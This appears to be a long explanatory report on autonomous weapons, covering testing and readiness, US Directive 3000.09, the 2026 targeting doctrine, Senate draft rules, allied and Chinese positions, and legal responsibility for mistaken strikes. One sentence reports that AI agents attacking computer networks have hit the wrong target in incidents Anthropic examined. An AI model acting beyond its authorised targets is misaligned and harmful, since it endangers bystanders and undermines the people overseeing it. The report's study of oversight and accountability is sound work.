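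A software update can invalidate much of this evidence. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing after changes, but testers must still choose how much to repeat. Rerunning old cases will show whether the update broke something that used to work. Testers should also keep some cases hidden from the developers, who may otherwise adjust the software to pass those particular cases.

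Finally, forces should record near misses, because they are more common than accidents. A unit that has no friendly-fire incidents in a year learns little about its failure rate, but if its operators stopped 20 wrong engagements, records of them could show where the next accident might come from. Hawley and colleagues describe organisations, such as air traffic control centres, that treat near misses as symptoms of a fault in the whole system. One manager told them that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen "noticeable" incidents every working day. By contrast, reports of Patriot near misses in the Gulf War did little to change the Army's view of the system. To record near misses, forces need data recorders and crews who can report mistakes without fear of punishment.

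### Rigour and speed

Training and testing take time that an enemy can use. FLYING's *Hegseth Orders Pentagon Drone Surge* quotes Hegseth as saying that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Drones and tactics change quickly, so after two years of testing, a system may be ready for ones the enemy no longer uses. Waiting also leaves people unprotected. For one evaluation, the DoD Inspector General (2026) sent staff to ten American military sites where drones had already intruded.

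Hegseth applied this argument in a memorandum on counter-drone systems that he signed on September 28, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat delays in approving such systems as operational risks. A corrected copy from November tells them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. ExecutiveGov lists other rules:

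- Officials must use test results and approvals from other services and agencies to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat.
- They must give interim or conditional approval when testing points to low or manageable risk.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

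The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the memorandum does not authorise compromises to public safety, and that a delivered system is not a success until operators have the training and permission to use it safely.

Sharing test data is sensible. If three services have each run 100 trials of the same system without a failure, each can only claim a failure rate below 3%, but together they can claim one below 1%. This only works if the trials are separate. If ten bases rely on one service's 100 trials, they can still only claim a rate below 3%. Bases that face the same threat may also have different surroundings. A jammer that worked well in the desert could interfere with aircraft at a base beside a civilian airport.

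The rule on material changes has a similar weakness, because someone has to judge whether a change matters before anyone has tested it. The memory setup made a large difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's game scores, but an official could easily have considered it a minor setting. Requiring a signed explanation for refusals but not for approvals also makes approval the easier choice. This may be a reasonable correction if officials have been too cautious, but requiring a short explanation for both would take little effort.

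Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. In a letter of October 19, 2026, its leaders wrote that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle is a good argument for that promise. Officials declared it ready for service in November 2025, although the commander of land forces had warned that it was not, according to Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*. About 30 soldiers then reported health problems linked to noise and vibration during an exercise, and the government withdrew the declaration. An independent review found "optimism bias" and a failure to act on soldiers' concerns.

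But performance in exercises and combat can also mislead buyers. Suppose 20 companies enter drones that each hit the right target 70% of the time, and each drone gets ten attempts. The chance that at least one drone scores ten out of ten is about 44%. The winner's perfect score would then be luck, so the buyer should test that drone again before ordering thousands.

Combat is also a poor test for rare mistakes. A buyer who looked only at the American Patriots' record against ballistic missiles in 2003, and not at the friendly aircraft they shot down, would have ordered more. Competitions should therefore include friendly and civilian objects and deduct many points for attacking them. They should also test more than the new equipment. In late 2026 a British battalion did well with drones in an exercise in Kenya but failed other tests of combat readiness, according to Fakti's *Deployment of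 British Battalion to Estonia Falls Through*. The Army is sending another unit to Estonia instead.

Project Agincourt has little time for repeated tests before the command's October 2027 deadline. Its letter gave no start date for operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes deadlines for guidance to the armed forces, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, but none for testing.

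The case for fielding a system quickly is strongest where a mistake does little harm or can be reversed. A sensor that only detects drones can go to bases early, and its users can report problems. Rigorous testing matters most for weapons that could hit an airliner or a friendly jet, because a later software fix can't undo deaths. An interim approval for such a weapon should limit where crews may use it, require an operator's consent to fire, and expire unless the unit sends back data.

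### Signs that a team is not ready

A commander can often see trouble before any formal test:

- The crew can explain what each control does, but not what the machine will do next in its current mode.
- The unit reports how many training events it has completed and can't say which performance objectives it has met.
- Every scenario in the final exercise is one the crew has seen before.
- Nobody can name the conditions in which the system failed during testing. Either the tests were too easy or the results never reached the unit.
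- The software, sensors or settings have changed since the last test of the crew and machine together.
- Operators almost never overrule the machine in exercises, or overrule it so often that they might as well switch it off.
- Months of heavy use have produced no reports of near misses.
- Junior members notice a problem in an exercise and mention it only afterwards.
- The crew can't do a basic version of the job, or stop safely, when an instructor turns the automation off.

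## What military doctrine requires of commanders and operators

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, requires senior commanders to use such weapons only in ways that match the weapons' testing and the operators' training. Giving a drone swarm to a crew that had never trained with one would break this rule even if the attack went well.

The directive is an internal policy, which the department can change or waive. Military *doctrine* is guidance on how to fight, such as how a staff should choose targets. Neither replaces the law of war, but both can specify in advance who has to notice an unforeseen event, who may stop the machine, and who is accountable for the result. Most of these texts are much clearer about who is accountable than about who has to notice the event.

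### Duties in Directive 3000.09

The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. It gives people duties throughout a weapon's life:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Designers | Leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"; show operators which actions are theirs, which are the machine's, and whether it is working; provide clear ways to switch functions on and off |
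| Testers | Test against an enemy who adapts; look for behaviour nobody expected; test again after changes |
| Military services | Certify operators' training; make sure operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits; watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests |
| Reviewing officials | Approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use |
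| Senior commanders | Use each weapon as engineers tested it and officials approved it; include it in mission planning |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |

The duties become vaguer as the attack gets closer. Designers have detailed instructions about displays and switches, while the operator has one sentence about care and the law. In the mission against the ammunition store, the service should have taught the operator that the software has no label for market stalls, but the directive doesn't specifically require anybody to look at the lane before the drone attacks. "Appropriate care" presumably includes looking, and a unit's own procedures may spell it out. Such general wording is defensible in a document that covers everything from homing missiles to drone swarms,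 but it leaves the unit to make sure that somebody looks.

The rules for testers deal with surprises more directly, requiring them to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which can arise when parts that work properly on their own interact. In 2003, for example, interference between Patriot radars produced a false track. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no specific time limit. In 1991, corrected Patriot software took ten days to get from release to Dhahran, arriving the day after a Scud missile hit a barracks there.

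### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must do so again before any unit uses them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the whole process.

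Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship or vehicle against very fast or very large attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

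The exemption for defending bases and ships makes sense because interceptors have to act quickly. But it would probably also cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the mode in which a battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. The exemption depends on what the weapon defends and what it targets, not on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. Exempt weapons still require testing, training and legal review, so someone should still consider those aircraft, but that person doesn't have to be senior enough to delay the weapon.

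The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber weapons, so it does not cover AI agents that attack computer networks. Yet the incidents that Anthropic examined in 2026 show that such agents can attack the wrong target.

Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023 and co-wrote the aircraft-identification study. The Arms Control Association thought the 2023 version was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying which review steps they must pass.

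### Lost links and unintended engagements

The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions poor communications only in a list of things that can cause a weapon to fail.

This probably changes little for semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator still has to select the targets, with or without a radio link. A drone that loses its link and continues to the approved ammunition store is still semi-autonomous. If its designers let it search for a substitute target, it has an autonomous mode and may need senior review.

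By definition, operators of operator-supervised weapons must be able to end an engagement even if the weapon system fails, and the definition of failure lists degraded communications as a possible cause. Together, these definitions seem to mean that a remote weapon must stop attacking when it loses contact with its supervisor, unless it has a backup link. If it continues to choose targets, it no longer qualifies as operator-supervised or for the exemptions that depend on that category. The directive doesn't make this explicit, but the promised update could do so in one sentence.

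An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A drone strike that hits the building its operator chose is still an unintended engagement if the blast kills people in a nearby market beyond those limits.

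The directive calls for the risk of such engagements to be "acceptable", and states that this doesn't mean eliminating risk by never firing. A missile battery that never fired wouldn't endanger friendly aircraft, but it also wouldn't protect the people it was meant to defend. The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds.

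### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers very different weapons. A Patriot crew may have only seconds to deal with a missile, so people have to exercise most of their judgment beforehand, when choosing the mode, while a drone crew watching an ammunition store may have an hour. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the wording as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. It also depends on the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

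The standard also applies to "the use of force", not necessarily to each target. It doesn't require constant control, so a commander may be able to meet it by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target before launch. Many states and campaigners instead want *meaningful human control*, which is meant to be stricter but has no agreed definition either.

There is a strong case for a flexible standard, since requiring a person to approve every shot would make some missile defences useless. But it is hard to tell when a commander has broken such a standard. Suppose a commander studies a map in the evening and lets a swarm search a town for three hours the next morning. One official could call that an appropriate level of judgment and another could call it no judgment at all, and the directive wouldn't settle the disagreement.

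A better rule could leave the level open but require a written statement, for each weapon, of which decisions a person makes, when, with what information, and what happens if that person does nothing. The same requirement should apply to improvised changes. The commanders who put Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 would then have had to write down that "bring your launchers to ready" was now also permission to fire, and somebody might have noticed the problem.

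### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, and the latest public version dates from 2018, but Bloomberg reviewed the new one for a report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that fast warfare and enemy advances may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice,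 while the chapter describes a possible future.

Whether monitoring is enough depends largely on what counts as an action. An AI initiates an action when it sends a drone to photograph the lane, and also when it sends one to bomb the store. Monitoring is probably enough for the photograph.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and acknowledges a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. An appendix keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. This makes clear who is responsible, but doesn't guarantee that the commander can know what is happening. For example, if an AI starts 120 actions an hour and the officer monitoring it needs a minute to check each one, the commander is responsible for 60 actions an hour that nobody has checked.

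The new version has more on reducing harm to civilians. The Pentagon approved it weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. It is unclear whether the doctrine reflects any lessons from that war. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help in such cases, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. This is a good use of a machine because schools are usually on maps, although maps would not show a market that opened that morning.

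### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. As of early December, no update appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have written a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

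The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them, and "robust", which it defines to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. The robustness requirement is ambitious because testers can't certify how a machine will behave in every situation its designers left out.

The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It doesn't mention mistaken attacks, so the update will have to deal with those separately.

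*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that chooses targets and directs drones. Officials now tend to look at the drone itself. Suppose targeting software combines several video feeds, mislabels a market stall as a truck and sends its position to an operator, who approves the target two seconds later. The drone that then flies there is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, although the mistake happened in the software.

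CSIS is right that a review should cover the software. But its proposal would apply to any military AI agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A more practical test would be whether the program's output can become a target before somebody has checked it against the original evidence.

People also have to apply the new wording. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by GAO, which surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a general estimate, and some were at an early stage. The staffing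 shortage is more worrying, because the office that helps teach these principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

The Pentagon is also in dispute with Anthropic over whether a supplier may restrict how armed forces use its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon holds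 that the law should set the limits on its use of AI, and the June memorandum adds that no company may be able to block or disable a system that troops depend on. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and an appeals court has upheld the decision, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Amodei's first argument is about whether the technology works and the Pentagon's is about who decides how it is used. Armed forces have good reason to fear a supplier that can switch off a system in battle, but a supplier may know of weaknesses in its model that the buyer doesn't.

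### The Senate's draft rules

Congress may turn some of this policy into law. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization bill for 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Liang lists what a weapon would need:

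- supervision by human operators, and a way for them to step in or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban AI or autonomous technology from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment. But that ban would be hard to enforce unless somebody defines "appropriate".

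The practical requirements are more valuable than the new phrase. If a drone attacked the market, investigators could learn from the records that the software had mistaken a stall for a truck. If an operator stopped the attack in time, other units could still consult a record of the near miss. Manual control is a limited safeguard because it needs a working link and an operator who is in practice. A separate section of the draft at least recognises the need for practice by requiring the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential military skills. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

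Several senators also proposed rules. The committee used substantial parts of Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would give the defence secretary 90 days to issue rules for a clear chain of command over each covered weapon. It would even cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets, closing part of the gap that worries CSIS.

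None of this is law yet. *Defense Readout* (2026), a November 17 briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. According to Liang, the version the House committee approved mainly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves the details to the department. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and the bill has not moved since. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027, both bills expire. The rules could well return, because the Senate committee based them on a bill co-written by Jack Reed, who is in line to become its chair.

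The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for developing doctrine. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports weak support in Congress for the Pentagon's similar plan. The Pentagon may go ahead anyway. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish such a command and notify Congress within 60 days, although its commander would need Senate confirmation and some of its buying powers may need a new law. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the planners' memo of November 30, which Vincent reports on. The people who write the detailed rules for crews may therefore start work before Congress has agreed on any principles.

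### Britain, NATO, Australia and China

Britain's defence ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, explains that this can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. It argues that a ship may have to fire at very fast missiles before a person could react. The policy is close to the American position and about as flexible. The ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, also make senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the organisation. An investigator can therefore identify a responsible officer, but that officer will not be supervising the system as it operates.

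NATO's AI strategy of 2021, which the alliance revised in 2024, requires clear human responsibility. It also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Pentagon adopted a nearly identical principle in 2020, and Directive 3000.09 repeats it. The principle works for a drone that turns towards the wrong building, but it fits the market case badly, because a drone that attacks the ammunition store on time is behaving as intended even though the lane has changed.

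Australia described a "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The system consists of many steps, including design, testing, training, rules of engagement and orders for the particular operation. No single person has to catch everything, and a mistake made at one step may be caught at the next. But most of the steps come before launch, so they help only with surprises that appear by then.

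China set out its position in papers submitted to the same talks, mainly in 2018 and 2022. It would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five to qualify, so one with an off switch would not be banned. "Acceptable" weapons must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is the strictest stopping rule of the four, since a drone that has lost its link would break it. But this is a diplomatic position, and China has no publicly known counterpart to Directive 3000.09 setting out what its crews must do.

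Applied to an unforeseen event during an attack, the texts compare as follows:

| Text | Who must notice? | Who may stop the machine? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Nobody in particular | The operator of a supervised weapon; any weapon must stop or ask if it can't keep to its limits | Those who authorise, direct or operate it |
| US targeting doctrine, 2026 | In future, whoever monitors the AI | Unclear from the published passages | The commander |
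| Senate draft, 2026 | The people in control, using data from the weapon | The operators | Commanders and operators |
| Britain, 2022 and 2024 | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | People, including senior officers for AI |
| NATO, 2021 | Nobody in particular | People, but the strategy doesn't name them | People, but the strategy doesn't name them |
| Australia, 2019 | People at each step, mostly before launch | Mainly commanders, through limits and orders | Those in charge at each step |
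| China, 2022 | Nobody in particular | People, at any time | Nobody in particular |

A unit can fill the gap in the "notice" column without waiting for a ministry. For the ammunition store, a commander could order the sensor operator to watch the original video, without the software's labels, for the last two minutes before the attack and to report aloud that the lane is clear. The drone holds unless the operator makes that report.

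## Who is legally responsible when the team causes harm

If the drone hits a market stall, investigators will first question the operator who reported that the lane was clear, but that operator may not be the person who broke the law. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on states and people, never on machines. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems provisionally agreed on this principle in its draft *Rolling text* (2025), which adds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

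After a mistaken attack, a prosecutor can charge a person with a crime, one state can demand reparations from another, and victims can sue a government or a company for damages. Each of these actions has its own legal test, so a state may owe reparations for an attack in which nobody committed a crime.

### Duties before and during an attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it. Many of its rules on protecting civilians still bind these countries as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required.

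Article 36 requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore give a conditional answer. For example, if they know that a drone's software has no label for market stalls, they could approve the drone for use against ships at sea but require an operator to watch the original video when it flies over a town.

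States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. It is also unclear when a software update calls for another review. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, calls this an open question for programs that recommend targets, because a supplier can retrain or replace the model after the review. In September 2026, American and French delegates listed reviews of modified systems among the unresolved issues, according to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

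Article 57 concerns the attack. The people who plan it or decide on it must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians
- refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A crew with an hour to watch the lane therefore has to check more than a crew with missiles already on their way.

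Under the same article, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies when a market opens beside the ammunition store.

### Cancelling an attack after the link has gone

The treaty doesn't specify to whom the change must become apparent. If it means the crew, they might not be breaking this particular rule when the drone continues without a link, because they can't see the change without video. On its own, this reading would give a force a reason to cut its own video feed, but the planners' other duties largely prevent that. Planners know that links fail, so they have to allow for it when they choose the weapon and write its lost-link routine.

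The law has never required every weapon to be recallable. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone may fly on for much longer. If there is a 2% chance in any given minute that civilians will enter an empty lane, the chance is about 0.7% over the last 20 seconds of a flight and about 60% (1 − 0.98⁴⁵) over 45 minutes. A planner who lets a drone continue for 45 minutes without a link can therefore hardly claim that civilians in the lane were unexpected.

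Planners can meet much of the duty in advance. The limits on terminal guidance help, because a drone that aborts when it no longer matches the target well is carrying out a cancellation that a person ordered earlier. Planners can also have a soldier or a second drone watch the lane over a separate link. If these measures aren't good enough and civilians might well arrive, they should choose another weapon or leave the target alone.

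Under the Geneva experts' draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can deactivate or destroy itself. Only self-deactivation would work for a jammed drone.

### The scattered tank formation

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the machine searches for a target. Suppose the brigade's drone swarm in Just Security's example finds the tank formation scattered, searches the surrounding farmland, mistakes a tracked harvester for a tank, and kills four farm workers.

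According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva experts explained in September 2026 that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that instead picks its own targets within a whole category, such as tanks, counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition depends on what a system can do, so this swarm would count even if it had found the formation intact. But no treaty bans such weapons, so classifying the swarm as one doesn't settle who is responsible for the deaths.

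Much depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the mistake. Consider three versions:

- *Known fault*: testers reported that the software mistakes one tracked farm vehicle in 20 for a tank, and the commander read the report.
- *Untested search*: the tests used only intact formations. Anyone who had asked what would happen if the tanks scattered could have found the fault.
- *Unforeseeable fault*: the tests covered scattered tanks and farm vehicles thoroughly, but messages between the drones combined in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

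The operator launched the swarm on orders. If they recognised the harvester and chose not to press a working stop button, they could be guilty of a war crime. If they were busy with another drone, they committed at most a military offence, such as dereliction of duty, and only if watching the swarm was part of their job.

For war crimes, the usual test comes from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means they meant to cause it or knew it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the court's judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty.

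Prosecutors might first consider charging the commander under Article 28, which covers *command responsibility*. The article makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a swarm can't commit a crime, because it has no intent. If the operator is also innocent, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could be liable. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether command responsibility could reach the commander who approved the original target.

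The Cove uses the term more broadly, for an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a model they neither built nor reviewed. In criminal law, that officer and the brigade commander would each answer for their own decisions. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander ordered the attack with the knowledge Article 30 requires.

A 5% chance of misidentifying one harvester is far from virtual certainty, but the risk grows with every farm vehicle the swarm passes. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 87% with 40 vehicles and over 99% with 100. A commander who had read the test report and knew that it was harvest time might therefore meet even this strict standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard in the Galić case, on the siege of Sarajevo, holding that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking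 civilians. National military courts can also punish negligence.

A tester who clearly reported the fault did the job properly. A tester who hid it could face discipline or a fraud charge, but liability for aiding a crime under the Rome Statute generally requires acting with the purpose of facilitating that crime, which few testers do.

The International Criminal Court can try only people, so it can't try the manufacturer. American law also gives military suppliers strong protection from civil suits. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company that disclosed the harvester problem would probably be protected from suits by the victims'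 families.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for everything its armed forces do and nobody has to identify a culprit. But it is responsible only if its forces broke the law, and international lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. If it doesn't, the state owes nothing for harm caused by an unforeseeable fault.

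The table gives the likely results:

| | Known fault | Untested search | Unforeseeable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Liable only for ignoring something they saw or had orders to watch | The same | The same |
| Commander | Possible war crime; more likely a military offence | Possible dereliction for not asking | Probably nothing |
| Tester | Nothing, after an honest report | Possible discipline | Nothing |
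| Manufacturer | Protected if it disclosed the fault | Possible contract dispute with the army | Probably nothing |
| State | Breach of the duty to take precautions | Probable breach of the duties on review and precautions | Possibly no breach |

People can make the same mistake without autonomous systems. In 2015 the targeting system of an American gunship pointed its crew to an empty field in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had, and attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the crew had not intended to hit a hospital.

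Assigning legal responsibility depends on investigators being able to find out what happened. Just Security describes the disputed use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to the operator. Some analysts think the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer denies this. Without records from the swarm, a court might not be able to tell a known fault from an unforeseeable one.

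### The gap and the crumple zone

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because one of them controls it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns to behave in ways its maker and operator could not predict, nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers who could be responsible when a weapon that makes its own choices kills someone. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the buyer that the machine might choose wrongly. Blaming the commander for a choice the machine made independently would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

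Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners, told the Geneva experts that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

The responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears. It fits the unforeseeable fault well, but in the untested search several people could have done better, including the commander, the testers and the officials who approved the tests. Each failure may be too small for a criminal conviction, which does not mean that nobody was at fault.

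In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can wrongly take the blame for a crash, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The disputed reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 fits this description.

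In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The backup driver had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators had also blamed the company's weak safety culture. The driver was clearly at fault, but so was Uber, because it relied on one bored person to catch the car's errors.

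These two worries can reinforce each other. If an army fears that nobody will be responsible for a swarm, it can add an operator with a stop button, who can then be blamed. Blaming the operator is fair only if they had a real chance to stop the attack. An operator who needs 35 seconds but has only 20 does not have that chance.

### Replies to the gap

The most direct reply is to blame whoever decided to deploy the weapon. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, argued in 2013 that a person remains responsible for sending an autonomous weapon into a particular environment, even if that person doesn't control each engagement. This argument works well for the known fault, and it also works for the untested search, because a commander can reasonably ask what happens if the tanks move.

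Schmitt's reply leaves no one guilty when a fault was unforeseeable, but the law accepts this with other weapons too. If an artillery shell lands in a village because of a defect that no inspection could have found, nobody has committed a crime. Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for every death may therefore be too strict. But the comparison is weaker when armies use autonomous weapons in large numbers, because one software fault can affect thousands of drones and the total harm becomes easier to predict.

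State responsibility covers more cases than individual criminal responsibility because it doesn't require proving a guilty mind or identifying a culprit, but it is hard to enforce. States usually can't be sued in each other's courts over what their forces do in war, and international courts can hear a case only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction in some way. Victims normally can't bring a case before an international court.

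In her 2016 article *War Torts*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the victim can claim compensation in civil law. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks and from weapons of any kind.

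Her later version would compensate the farm workers' families whichever fault killed the workers. It would give the state a reason to test more, since the state would pay for faults it failed to find. But her version can't produce a criminal conviction, and for some families money would be a poor substitute. The states that use the most force would pay the most, so they have little reason to agree to it.

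### What happened after Iran Air Flight 655

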